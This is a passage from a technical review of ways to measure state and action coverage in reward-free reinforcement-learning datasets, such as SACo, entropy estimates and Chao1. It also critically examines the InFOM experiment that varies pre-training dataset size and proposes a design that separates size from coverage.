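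The correlation of 0.76 suggests that the number of occupied cells was not proportional to the number of transitions, since that would have given a correlation of 1. Some states must have recurred. But some positive correlation was almost guaranteed, because a dataset cannot occupy more cells than it has states, and adding recordings never empties a cell. When size and diversity rise together, their effects are also harder to separate, because an improvement from a larger dataset could come from either.

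One warning sign is a large share of cells with a single visit. The Chao1 estimator, which *StateCraft* (2026) applies to recordings of clicks in simulated file systems, uses these cells to guess how many others the data have missed:

$$\hat S = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2},$$

where $S_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of distinct states observed, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers seen exactly once and exactly twice. The training data contained 5,615 distinct states, 890 of them seen once and 530 seen twice, so the estimate is about 6,362 and the data appear to cover 88 per cent. This is 88 per cent of what the same collection method would eventually find, and not of everything the environment contains. In sessions of twenty recordings each, the agent reached on average only 9.6 per cent of the folders. For the trembling robot, Chao1 would correctly estimate about 17 billion cells, all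 of them around one posture.

### Counting only what matters for the task

Researchers often measure diversity by dividing a few chosen dimensions of the state into bins and counting the cells that the data visits. Two position coordinates with 200 bins each give 40,000 cells, so a million transitions average 25 per cell, and the count can distinguish a robot that travels from one that only trembles in place. *METRA* (2023), which introduces a method for learning skills without rewards, counts positions along a line for a Cheetah and positions on the floor for an Ant, a Quadruped and a Humanoid. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) also counts positions in a maze, so two states with the same position and different velocities count as one. For Atari games, *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) counts the coordinates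 that the player's character reaches, both within each episode and over the agent's lifetime.

The choice of which state dimensions to count can change how diverse a method's data appear. In the experiments of *METRA*, exploration methods that seek novelty in the full state mostly produced chaotic movements and failed to cover the floor, even with the relatively simple Ant. A robot can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without walking anywhere. Such data could score very high on a count over all the dimensions but would score low on a count of floor positions.

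However, the experimenter has to choose which dimensions to measure before knowing the goal. Floor position is a sensible choice if future goals are places to reach, but a bad one for Walker's flip task, where the body's rotation matters much more than its location. Hollenstein and colleagues suggest measuring coverage in the space of possible goals, such as the positions a robot's hand has reached, because many joint configurations put the hand in the same place. This works only if the unseen goal belongs to the family of goals the experimenter had in mind.

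### SACo

Counting states leaves out what the agent did in them. *State-action coverage*, or SACo, counts unique pairs of a state and an action. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it as

$$\mathrm{SACo}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{u_{s,a}(\mathcal{D})}{u_{s,a}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $u_{s,a}$ is the number of unique pairs and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference dataset of the same size from the same environment. The reference is everything that an agent recorded while learning the task online, which should be varied because the agent's behaviour changed as it improved. If a dataset of 100,000 transitions contains 30,000 unique pairs and its reference contains 60,000, its SACo is 0.5. For large datasets, an algorithm called HyperLogLog estimates the number of unique pairs without storing them all.

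Because the reference dataset is the same size, SACo separates variety from quantity better than a raw count does. But it still has the grid problem. If states are continuous and nearly every state-action pair is unique, both counts approach the number of transitions, and SACo approaches 1 for every dataset. The score also depends on the reference, so a narrow reference makes any dataset look diverse.

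### Entropy by counting

Entropy takes into account how evenly the data are spread. If a share $p_i$ of the data falls in cell $i$, the *Shannon entropy* is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The entropy $H$ is largest when all the shares are equal. Its exponential, $e^H$, is the *perplexity*, which we can read as an effective number of cells. The table gives these measures for the two datasets from the concentrability example, where the red cube is in the drawer, in the gripper, on the table or on the blue cube.

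| Dataset | Shares, in that order | Occupied cells | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25, 0.25, 0.4, 0.1 | 4 | 1.29 | 3.6 |
| B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 3 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| B with 1 per cent stacks added | 0.297, 0.297, 0.396, 0.01 | 4 | 1.13 | 3.1 |

Adding the stacks to dataset B barely changes its entropy, but it makes the concentrability coefficient for a stacking policy finite instead of infinite. The cell count increases, but a new state with a cube on the floor would have increased it by the same amount.

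The two measures can differ greatly on real data. *StateCraft* has 5,615 distinct states, but their entropy is 6.70 bits, equivalent to an effective number of about 104 states, because a small set of common states accounts for most of the recorded time.

Entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of occupied cells. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses this bound to justify SACo as a simpler substitute. It also proves that merging equivalent states cannot raise the entropy of the recorded transitions. Including an irrelevant detail in the state can raise it. If the table lamp takes one of eight colours at random and the state includes the colour, the entropy of the states rises by $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$, even though the arm behaves as before.

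### Nearest-neighbour entropy

For continuous states, researchers can avoid the grid by looking at the distance from each state to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the data. Where neighbours are close, the data are dense. Suttle, Suresh and Nieto-Granda (2025), in *Behavioral Entropy-Guided Dataset Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard estimates of density and entropy for $n$ states in $d$ dimensions:

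$$\hat f(x_i) = \frac{k\,\Gamma(d/2+1)}{n\,\pi^{d/2}R_i^{\,d}}, \qquad \hat H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln \hat f(x_i),$$

where $R_i$ is the distance from state $x_i$ to its $k$-th neighbour and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. In one dimension, the density simplifies to $k/(2nR_i)$. Take four positions, 0, 1, 2 and 4, with $k = 1$. The nearest neighbours are 1, 1, 1 and 2 away, so the densities are 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/16, and the entropy is $(3\ln 8 + \ln 16)/4 \approx 2.25$.

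Unlike a cell count, this estimate does not keep rising as similar recordings accumulate. Doubling the data roughly halves the distances in one dimension, and the two changes cancel. But the estimate depends on units. Measuring positions in millimetres instead of metres adds $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ per dimension, so entropies from different robots are not comparable. If two states are identical and $k$ is 1, the distance is zero and the formula gives no finite value.

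Neighbour-based measures of diversity also have the weaknesses of the distances they use. Straight-line distance combines joint angles and velocities even though they are different kinds of quantity, and it may mean very little between two camera images. *METRA* instead uses *temporal distance*, the smallest number of steps from one state to another. This does not depend on how the state is represented, but the agent has to learn it from data. Hollenstein and colleagues found that neighbour-based density estimates are also wrong near the edges of the state space, where a robot often ends up when it pushes against its limits.

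### Behavioural entropy

Suppose a collector finds a rare state. Shannon entropy fixes how much that should count. Suttle and colleagues use *behavioural entropy*, which makes it adjustable by passing each probability through a function that economists use to model how people perceive probabilities:

$$w(p) = e^{-\beta(-\ln p)^\alpha}, \qquad H^B = -\sum_i w(p_i)\ln w(p_i).$$

For $M$ possible cells, $\beta$ is set to $(\ln M)^{1-\alpha}$, which keeps the maximum at the uniform distribution. The formula is Shannon entropy when $\alpha = 1$ and gives rare states more weight when $\alpha$ is below 1.

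In the example with four cube locations, adding 1 per cent stacks to dataset B raised the Shannon entropy by about 0.05. The same change raised behavioural entropy by 0.20, from 1.08 to 1.28, with $\alpha = 0.5$, but by only 0.002 with $\alpha = 2$. An experimenter who expects unusual goals might prefer a low $\alpha$, but the right value cannot be determined from the unlabelled data. The performance of agents trained on the resulting datasets was also sensitive to $\alpha$.

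Estimating behavioural entropy in continuous spaces is even harder. At a fixed $k$, the nearest-neighbour estimate remains biased however much data there is, and no correction is known, unlike for Shannon entropy. Part of the error bound shrinks as $(k/n)^{2/d}$, so halving that part in 17 dimensions at a fixed $k$ takes about 360 times as much data. Researchers therefore usually compress the state into fewer features first. To train their collector, Suttle and colleagues also simplified the formula by setting $d = 1$, so the collector maximises only a loose approximation of the entropy as defined. Their evidence about coverage consists of two-dimensional plots onto which they projected 10,000 states sampled from each dataset.

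### Bounding boxes and other measures of spread

An approach that needs much less computation records only the smallest and largest value in each dimension. These values define a box around the data, and the coverage score is the box's volume divided by the volume of the whole state space. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021) tried this ratio in *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found no correlation with either exploration or performance, and dropped it.

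The box's volume can fail as a measure of diversity because two states in opposite corners are enough to produce a box that fills the entire space. The volume also shrinks quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Data that span 80 per cent of the range in every dimension score 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.02 in 17. Swazinna and colleagues add that the true limits of the state space may be unknown.

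Averaging the side lengths of the box avoids the problem of shrinking volume but still counts an empty middle as covered. Another alternative, the *nuclear norm*, adds up the variances of the data along every dimension, so it can score data clustered at the extremes higher than evenly spread data. On a line from −1 to 1, evenly spread data have a variance of 1/3, while data from a robot that is always stuck at one end or the other, equally often, have a variance of 1. When Hollenstein and colleagues moved two clusters of artificial data apart, neither measure reflected the unexplored region between them.

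Their own proposal, *uniform relative entropy*, compares the data distribution $Q$ with a uniform distribution $U$ in both directions:

$$X_{U\text{rel}} = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,Q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,U),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. The best score is 0. Two cells with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 score −0.88. One version of the estimator correctly gave lower scores when points piled up at the boundary, but it reached its built-in limits on extreme distributions. The measure also assumes that uniform coverage is the ideal, and its inventors recommend a different target if someone already knows roughly where the goal is.

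### Comparison with a target policy

Once the labels and a candidate policy are available, the dataset can be checked more directly. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training a classifier to distinguish the recorded state-action pairs from those the policy would visit in a learned model. The classifier's output gives each recorded pair a weight $w_i$, which reflects how often the policy would visit it relative to how often it appears in the dataset. The *effective sample size*, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, estimates how much of the dataset is useful. If this is 500 for a dataset of 10,000, 95 per cent of the data are irrelevant to that policy.

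Effective sample size can mislead when states are missing from the dataset. For the stacking policy from the concentrability example, dataset A has an effective sample size of 47 per cent, and dataset B, which contains no stacks, has 79 per cent. B looks better because it has no recorded pairs from stacks that could receive a large weight. A map of the occupied cells, which the same work also recommends, would show that the stacks are missing.

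### How well the measures predict success

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* tests SACo on 150 datasets from six simple environments with deterministic dynamics. The data came from five sources: a random policy, an expert, a mixture of the two, an expert that acted at random 20 per cent of the time, and the full training history of an online agent. Within each environment all the datasets were the same size, so the comparison isolates the effect of how the data were collected. The study trained nine algorithms on every dataset with five random seeds, for 6,750 runs in total.

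The researchers also measured trajectory quality, which is the average return scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 1. Ordinary Q-learning and closely related algorithms needed high SACo. Behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, needed high trajectory quality. Algorithms that keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour did well when either score was high, or when both were moderate. Replacing SACo with an entropy estimate gave similar results. The value of diversity therefore depends on the algorithm, so testing only one algorithm cannot establish it in general.

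Santos and colleagues similarly found that, across six environments, datasets with higher entropy tended to produce better policies, both for ordinary Q-learning and for a conservative variant called CQL. Some low-entropy datasets also did well. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, data covering all the state-action pairs gave ordinary Q-learning a normalised reward of 0.94, while mostly expert data covering 68 per cent of them gave 0.97. CQL learned well from near-optimal data with low coverage, and enforcing full coverage brought no substantial gain.

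The strongest correlation comes from factory scheduling, where an agent assigns the steps of many jobs to machines and tries to finish them as early as possible. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) trained their offline algorithm on schedules from simple dispatching rules, a genetic algorithm, both combined, and random choices. The gap is how much longer the agent's schedules took than the best known ones.

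| Training data | Schedules per problem | SACo | Trajectory quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 16 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 12.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 200 | 2.96 | 0.89 | 13.1% |
| Both combined | 216 | 3.96 | 0.81 | 11.3% |
| Random | 100 | 7.70 | 0.58 | 10.7% |

With four more datasets included, which mixed random choices into the dispatching rules, the rank correlation between SACo and the gap was −0.946 (p = 0.0006), so broader coverage went with better schedules. SACo was the only metric with a significant correlation. The correlation was 0.157 (p = 0.71) for trajectory quality and 0.578 (p = 0.14) for a nearest-neighbour distance to high-quality schedules.

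The datasets differ in size, so SACo here reflects quantity as well as variety. Quantity cannot be the whole explanation, because random data did better than the genetic algorithm's data despite having half as many schedules. Eight datasets are also a small sample. Van Remmerden and colleagues argue that scheduling suits random data unusually well because every schedule has the same number of steps and every step has an informative reward. When they gave each recording a 10 per cent chance of ending at every step, random data went from the best source to the worst, with a gap of 39 per cent against 27 per cent for the dispatching rules. Most robot tasks are more like this altered version, because a robot that acts at random may fall over before it reaches anything useful.

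Higher coverage can accompany worse performance. In *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022) ran 14,400 experiments in which agents learned online with different amounts and types of random noise in their actions. The correlation between coverage, measured by uniform relative entropy, and the quality of the learned policy was −0.03 overall. It was 0.87 in Mountain Car, where the agent must travel far to find any reward, and −0.88 in Reacher, where an arm moves to a target. These agents were learning a known task while they explored, so wandering away from it interfered with their learning, a problem that reward-free collection does not have.

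All four studies trained agents on data that included rewards for the task. They show that diversity can matter when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, but they do not test whether any of these metrics predicts how well a pre-trained agent will adapt to a goal chosen later.

### What state coverage misses

A dataset can contain many states but very few actions. If the table shakes and rolls the cubes into every possible position while the arm only ever moves left, the recordings cover the states extremely well but give no evidence about what happens when the arm moves right. Swazinna and colleagues make this argument against relying on a random environment for exploration. They instead fit a model to the recorded actions and use its average standard deviation to estimate how varied the behaviour was in each state, although this tends to overestimate variety in states that rarely appear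 in the data. SACo also reflects the lack of varied actions, because it counts state-action pairs.

*Start-goal pairings* need a separate count because counts of states or state-action pairs don't capture them. Suppose one dataset is a single recording of an agent travelling down a corridor of 100 cells, and another covers the same corridor with 33 trips of four cells each, every trip starting where another ended. Both include all 100 cells, but the long recording contains 4,950 pairs of an earlier cell and a later one, while the short trips contain 198. An agent trained on the short trips has to stitch them together to travel the full length, so the second dataset is a harder test of the same goals.

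The variety of tasks in a dataset is hard to measure without first defining what a task is. In a simulated kitchen, *METRA* counts how many of six predefined tasks an agent happens to complete. Most methods reached the maximum for total coverage, so the researchers used stricter versions of the count to tell them apart. The count also gives little information about tasks outside those six.

State-action coverage measured on pooled data does not reflect how many *environments* the data came from. Records from ten buildings might have the same coverage as records from one if they contain the same indoor temperatures and thermostat settings, but only the ten-building dataset shows how differently buildings respond to the same setting.

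## Experiments that vary the size of the pre-training set

The most direct way to test whether more reward-free data helps is to pre-train one method on datasets of different sizes and change nothing else. Zheng and colleagues did this with InFOM, using 1,000 to 1 million transitions, and larger datasets gave higher returns. They suspect that an agent with more data is less likely to meet an intention it never saw in pre-training. Several other explanations also fit the result, because InFOM uses the reward-free data for more than one purpose and too little data could hurt any of these uses.

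### Inferring an intention

Suppose a recording shows the robot arm reaching for the red cube. The person controlling the arm might intend to lift the cube or push it aside, and these intentions lead to different futures. InFOM represents an intention as a vector $z$ of 128 or 512 numbers. The recordings don't include intentions, so a network called the *encoder* infers them from the next state and action, $(s', a')$. It outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution over $z$.

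Zheng and colleagues assume that consecutive transitions share an intention, so the arm's next move is a clue to what the person wanted a moment earlier. The method only works if this assumption holds, and they acknowledge that two consecutive state-action pairs may not always capture the intention behind a whole trajectory.

The encoder trains together with an occupancy model $q(s_f \mid s,a,z)$, which predicts future states for a given intention. The aim is to make the recorded future states as likely as possible under the model. Computing that likelihood directly would require an average over all possible intentions, so InFOM maximises a lower bound:

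$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(s_f \mid s,a)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\log q(s_f \mid s,a,z) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_e(z \mid s',a')\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p_e(z \mid s',a')$ is the *posterior*, the encoder's distribution for one recording, and $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ is the *prior*, a standard Gaussian. The bound is high when $z$ helps predict future states. The divergence, multiplied by $\lambda$, penalises posteriors that differ from the prior. When $\lambda$ is large, a vector drawn from the prior should resemble one the encoder would produce.

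The derivation assumes that $\lambda$ is at least 1. Zheng and colleagues argue that rescaling the inputs justifies any non-negative value, and they use 0.05 for Cheetah and 0.005 for Quadruped. Fine-tuning draws its intentions from the prior, and with a penalty this weak, parts of the prior may correspond to no recorded behaviour.

### Predicting where an intention leads

To generate a future state, InFOM starts with random noise and gradually moves it towards a realistic state. A network called a *vector field* gives the velocity at each moment. *Flow matching* trains this network by drawing a straight line from a noise sample $\epsilon$ to a real state $s$. At time $t$ between 0 and 1, the point on the line is $s^t = (1-t)\epsilon + ts$, and the network learns to output the velocity $s - \epsilon$. If the noise is −1 and the recorded position of a cube is 3, the point at $t = 0.25$ is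 0 and the velocity is 4. After training, InFOM generates a state in ten steps, each of which moves the point by a tenth of the predicted velocity.

The occupancy model has to generate distant states as well as the present one. For this it uses a recursive property of the occupancy measure:

$$p(s_f \mid s,a,z) = (1-\gamma)\,\delta_s(s_f) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(s_f \mid s',a',z)\big],$$

where $\delta_s$ puts all its probability on the current state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 1 per cent of the distribution is the current state, and the other 99 per cent is whatever the next state and action lead to. The training loss has matching parts:

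$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big\|v(t,s^t,s,a,z) - (s-\epsilon)\big\|^2 + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big\|v(t,\bar s_f^{\,t},s,a,z) - \bar v(t,\bar s_f^{\,t},s',a',z)\big\|^2.$$

The network $\bar v$ is a slowly updated copy of the vector field $v$. It generates a future state $\bar s_f$ from the next state and action, and $\bar s_f^{\,t}$ is a point on the line from the noise to that state. So the model learns about the distant future mostly from its own predictions one step later. The method can also stitch trajectories together, because these predictions carry information between trajectories that share some transitions.

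Zheng and colleagues checked whether the inferred vectors correspond to recognisable behaviour. On a task in which the arm moves a blue block from left to right, they projected the vectors into two dimensions. InFOM's vectors for picking and placing formed separate clusters, while those from HILP and FB were mixed together. Such a projection is weak evidence at best, but InFOM also predicted future states with lower error than versions that used HILP or FB vectors.

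### Fine-tuning on the labelled set

Fine-tuning begins with a reward predictor $\hat r$, which InFOM fits to the labels by squared error. InFOM then draws an intention from the prior, generates 16 future states for each state-action pair, and averages their predicted rewards:

$$Q_z(s,a) = \frac{1}{16(1-\gamma)}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\hat r\big(s_f^{(i)}\big).$$

If 4 of the 16 futures show a finished stack worth 1 and the others are worth 0, the estimate is $100 \times 4/16 = 25$.

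Each intention gives a different estimate, and the agent would like to follow the best one. Taking the maximum over a handful of sampled intentions is unstable, so InFOM trains a single network $Q$ with an *expectile loss*:

$$L^\mu(x) = |\mu - \mathbb{1}(x<0)|\,x^2, \qquad x = Q_z(s,a) - Q(s,a).$$

With $\mu = 0.9$, the loss gives estimates above $Q$ nine times the weight of estimates below it. If half the intentions give an estimate of 80 and half give 20, the loss is smallest at $Q = 74$, compared with an average of 50. On Quadruped jump and one OGBench task, this method performed 44 per cent better than taking the maximum over 32 intentions, with an eighth of the variance.

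Finally, the policy learns to choose actions with a high $Q$ while staying close to the actions in the labelled data. It starts from a policy that imitates the reward-free data, so pre-training affects the result through both the initial policy and the occupancy model.

In the formal description, labelled tuples contain only a state, an action and a reward. But the fine-tuning algorithm also draws the next state and next action from the labelled set, and uses them to keep training the encoder and the occupancy model. Fine-tuning therefore continues pre-training on new transitions, which matters a great deal for the size experiment.

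### The main results

Zheng and colleagues compared InFOM with eight other methods on 36 tasks with numerical states, 16 from ExORL and 20 from OGBench, and on 4 OGBench tasks with camera images. The unlabelled set had 5 million transitions for ExORL and 1 million for OGBench, and the labelled set had 500,000 for each. They report a median improvement of 1.8 times in returns and 36 per cent higher success rates.

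Averaging their results over the tasks in each domain shows where the gains came from. ExORL scores are returns out of 1,000, and OGBench scores are success rates.

| Domain | InFOM | Best other method | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 177 | MBPO + ReBRAC | 259 |
| Walker | 381 | MBPO + ReBRAC | 309 |
| Quadruped | 512 | MBPO + ReBRAC | 539 |
| Jaco arm | 727 | IQL | 68 |
| Cube, one block | 78% | MBPO + ReBRAC | 88% |
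| Cube, two blocks | 11% | IQL | 4% |
| Scene | 32% | IQL | 14% |
| Puzzle, 4 × 4 | 18% | MBPO + ReBRAC | 5% |
| Four image tasks | 35% | FB + IQL | 27% |

IQL and ReBRAC are offline RL algorithms that use the reward-free data only to pre-train an imitation policy. MBPO + ReBRAC also pre-trains a model of single transitions and uses it to generate extra training data. FB + IQL pre-trains forward-backward representations and then fine-tunes with IQL.

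The largest gap was on the Jaco arm. The arm's reward is sparse, and when Zheng and colleagues gave ReBRAC a denser reward on two of the arm tasks, the gap shrank by a factor of 3.6. On Cheetah, InFOM had the lowest average of the nine methods, mainly because its returns on the two walking tasks were low and varied widely between random seeds. MBPO + ReBRAC and ReBRAC both did better than InFOM at moving a single block. On the task closest to the stacking example, placing one of two blocks on the other, InFOM succeeded 2.8 per cent of the time, while the next best method succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time.

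Every method received the same data in these comparisons, so they provide little evidence about how much data is necessary. InFOM's advantage over the other methods was largest on tasks other than the two in the size experiment.

### From 1,000 to 1 million transitions

Zheng and colleagues pre-trained InFOM on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million ExORL transitions. They then fine-tuned each model on the same reward-labelled dataset and measured returns on Cheetah run and Quadruped jump, with eight random seeds. Larger pre-training sets yielded higher returns on both tasks. They plot the returns but provide neither a table nor a statistical model of how returns grow with size.

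In the main experiments, InFOM scored 97.6 on Cheetah run, less than a tenth of the maximum, and 626 on Quadruped jump. The differences in the Cheetah result are therefore between agents that all run poorly.

The plots mark 1 million transitions as the standard setting, but the description of the main ExORL experiments gives 5 million. If 5 million is correct, this experiment stops at a fifth of the data used in the main runs and doesn't show whether returns were still rising between 1 million and 5 million transitions.

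The 500,000 labelled transitions also affect how to interpret the experiment. The figures in the table depend on the assumptions that Zheng and colleagues used their standard settings of 1 million pre-training updates with 256 transitions each, and that the unlabelled and labelled sets did not overlap.

| Unlabelled transitions | Average uses of each one in pre-training | Distinct transitions in both stages |
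|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 256,000 | 501,000 |
| 10,000 | 25,600 | 510,000 |
| 100,000 | 2,560 | 600,000 |
| 500,000 | 512 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 256 | 1,500,000 |

The pre-training set grows a thousandfold, but the total number of distinct transitions only triples. Even an agent with 1,000 unlabelled transitions sees half a million transitions, including actions and next states, before the evaluation. The same exploration algorithm collected the unlabelled and labelled data, so the labelled set should cover mostly the same states.

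Half a million labelled transitions may be enough for these tasks with almost no reward-free data. Neither ReBRAC nor IQL pre-trains an occupancy model, but in the main experiments ReBRAC scored 97.2 on Cheetah run, almost the same as InFOM, and IQL scored 628.5 on Quadruped jump. InFOM learned faster than several other methods during fine-tuning on both tasks, but the results of the size experiment include only final returns.

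A low return after pre-training on 1,000 transitions might therefore mean that the bad start did lasting harm, rather than that the agent lacked information. Running InFOM on the labelled set without pre-training would help to distinguish these explanations. If that agent did better than the one pre-trained on 1,000 transitions, a tiny pre-training set would be worse than none. The size experiment does not include this run, and it varies the size only for InFOM.

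### The conjecture about unseen intentions

Zheng and colleagues conjecture that a large, diverse dataset reduces the chance of sampling an unseen intention, meaning a vector $z$ unlike those the encoder produced for the recordings in pre-training. An unseen intention is different from an unseen goal, because the recordings could include stacked cubes while the encoder's vectors still leave much of the prior uncovered.

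The conjectured failure is plausible. When fine-tuning draws an unfamiliar $z$, the occupancy model may generate unrealistic future states, and the reward predictor may assign them high rewards. The expectile loss then increases the overestimate because it favours high values. If an action's true value is 40, and the estimate is 40 for 90 per cent of intentions and 100 for the rest, the average is 46, but the expectile with $\mu = 0.9$ is 70, so the agent would greatly overvalue the action.

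In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues changed fine-tuning to draw intentions from the posterior, using the encoder and the recorded next state and action, instead of from the prior. This should reduce the number of unfamiliar intention vectors. Across Walker flip, Quadruped jump and two OGBench tasks, with eight seeds, performance was only 7 per cent better with the posterior. They concluded that InFOM is robust to unseen intentions.

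That conclusion weakens the conjecture, because if unseen intentions do little harm, avoiding them cannot explain much of the benefit of a larger dataset. At the standard dataset size, the agent could gain at most about 7 per cent on average by switching from prior to posterior intentions. Unseen intentions are therefore unlikely to explain any large gain from still more data.

The conjecture could still hold for small datasets. Zheng and colleagues ran the posterior experiment on models with their standard amount of pre-training data, whose encoders may already have covered most of the prior. An encoder trained on only 1,000 transitions might cover far less of it, so the difference between the two ways of sampling could be much larger. The four tasks also did not include Cheetah run.

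Some further evidence comes from a variant with a fixed list of 256 intention vectors. Fine-tuning chooses only from this list, instead of drawing any point from a continuous prior. Performance fell by 11 per cent on two ExORL tasks and by 78 per cent on two OGBench tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the encoder may never have used some of the 256 vectors, and a short list may be too coarse to describe the behaviour in the data.

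Fine-tuning poses another difficulty for the conjecture, because the encoder then processes the labelled transitions as well, and its vectors no longer come from only 1,000 recordings. Zheng and colleagues average the scores measured after 400,000, 450,000 and 500,000 fine-tuning updates. For the conjecture to hold, intentions unseen during pre-training would have to cause early damage that hundreds of thousands of later updates did not repair.

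Repeating the comparison between prior and posterior at every dataset size would be an easy test of the conjecture. If unseen intentions explain the trend, the posterior's advantage should be large at 1,000 transitions and shrink towards 7 per cent as the dataset grows. If it stays near 7 per cent throughout, something else is responsible for the trend.

### Other explanations for the trend

The simplest alternative explanation is overfitting. With 1,000 transitions, pre-training uses each one about 256,000 times, so fine-tuning may start from networks that have memorised them. The hyperparameters may add to the problem. Zheng and colleagues chose them on one task per domain, and for Cheetah and Quadruped those were the same two tasks as in the size experiment. They probably used a large dataset to choose them, so a weak penalty and a vector of 512 numbers may suit 1,000 transitions badly.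 Stronger regularisation or earlier stopping might recover some of the lost performance without new data.

More data could also make the *occupancy model more accurate* for intentions it has already seen, even if the new data only adds examples of the same behaviour and doesn't increase coverage. This would reduce the distance between the true and learned distributions of future states, which appears in the error bound for $Q$. The theorem of Ni and colleagues describes a similar effect for a different method. As the dataset grows, that method's learned policy approaches the one it would learn from unlimited data, up to an approximation error.

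Zheng and colleagues do not specify how they picked the smaller sets, which also matters. If they took 1,000 transitions at random from 1 million, only about one in a thousand would have its successor in the sample. InFOM learns about distant states by matching its own predictions at the next state, and for almost all the sampled transitions, the sample would contain no transition starting from that next state to correct those predictions. If they took the first 1,000 transitions instead, the data would be a single episode from the start of the collector's training, so the larger sets would also contain behaviour from a more experienced collector.

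The initial policy also changes with the size of the dataset. A policy trained to imitate 1,000 transitions could be a poor starting point for fine-tuning even if the occupancy model were perfect. ReBRAC and IQL start from the same kind of imitation policy but have no occupancy model, so running them at all five sizes would show how much of the trend comes from the initial policy.

Finally, larger sets may help because they are *more varied*. The correlation between size and the number of occupied grid cells is 0.67 for Cheetah and 0.86 for Quadruped, an average of 0.76. The axes of the coverage plots are labelled up to only 8,000 cells for Cheetah and 20,000 for Quadruped. A million Cheetah transitions in about 8,000 cells would average 125 per cell, so the grid probably used cells wider than 0.01 or left out some of the 17 dimensions. The cell count may therefore measure spread reasonably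 well, but size and coverage still rise together in this experiment.

### Separating size from coverage

A better experiment would vary size and coverage independently. For Cheetah, a researcher could build four pre-training sets from the same collector's recordings:

| | 2,000 occupied cells | 8,000 occupied cells |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 transitions | 5 per cell | 1.25 per cell |
| 100,000 transitions | 50 per cell | 12.5 per cell |

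Comparing the two sets of 10,000 transitions would measure the effect of coverage at a fixed size, and comparing the two sets with 2,000 cells would measure the effect of size at a fixed coverage. Returns should rise with size at fixed coverage if overfitting or estimation error explains the trend, and with coverage at fixed size if variety explains it. Both explanations could be true, and coverage might help only when each cell has enough transitions, so the design needs all four sets.

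The researcher would need to select short recorded segments instead of isolated transitions, so that the sets do not also differ in how often a transition's successor is missing. They should select a new dataset for each seed, because results with a small set could depend heavily on which recordings it contains. They would also need to tune the hyperparameters separately for each of the four sets.

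Fine-tuning on 500,000 labelled transitions from the same collector could hide most of the differences between the four pre-training sets. Experimenters could avoid this by freezing the encoder and occupancy model after pre-training. Alternatively, they could withhold next states and actions from the labelled data, as in the formal description of the problem, so that the agent has to learn the dynamics from the reward-free set.

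The compute needed is modest. Zheng and colleagues report that a run with numerical states takes at most 4 hours on a single GPU. Four datasets, two tasks and eight seeds make 64 runs, or at most 256 GPU-hours, not counting hyperparameter tuning.

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) compared diverse with repetitive robot training data. A 14-billion-parameter model made 50 per cent progress on simple pick-and-place tasks after training on diverse data and 33 per cent after training on repetitive data. Both versions trained for 50,000 steps, but their datasets may have differed in size.

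### Later experiments on pre-training

No later work appears to have repeated the InFOM experiment at different dataset sizes. *Occupancy Modeling via Drifting* (Uhrich, Bagatella et al., 2026) is the closest successor in method. It also pre-trains a generative occupancy model on reward-free trajectories and then uses a small labelled set. The paper examines how much of the variety in possible futures the model must capture, which type of generative model works best, and how to obtain a policy from it. The model generates a future state in one step instead of InFOM's ten. This makes it possible to improve the policy by differentiating directly through the occupancy model, so the method does not need the separate $Q$ network that InFOM trains. The paper reports better performance on standard benchmarks. The model and the policy training can both change the results, so the effect of dataset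 size on InFOM may not carry over to this method.

*ABI* (2026) plots performance against "pretraining samples" for 13 datasets with three seeds. The method pre-trains representations without training a policy alongside them, and its scores improved faster and more steadily than those of methods that train both together. A sample here is one use of a transition in an update, so the sample count is the number of updates times the batch size. A million updates with batches of 1,024 count as about 1 billion samples whether the dataset contains 1 million distinct transitions or 10 million. The curve therefore shows the effect of training longer on a given dataset. In the InFOM experiment, by contrast, the number of distinct transitions changed while the length of training probably stayed fixed.

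More updates may improve a model that has not finished learning from a large dataset, but on 1,000 transitions they may only increase overfitting. An experiment that varied both the dataset size and the number of updates could show whether InFOM did poorly with small sets because it trained on them for too long.

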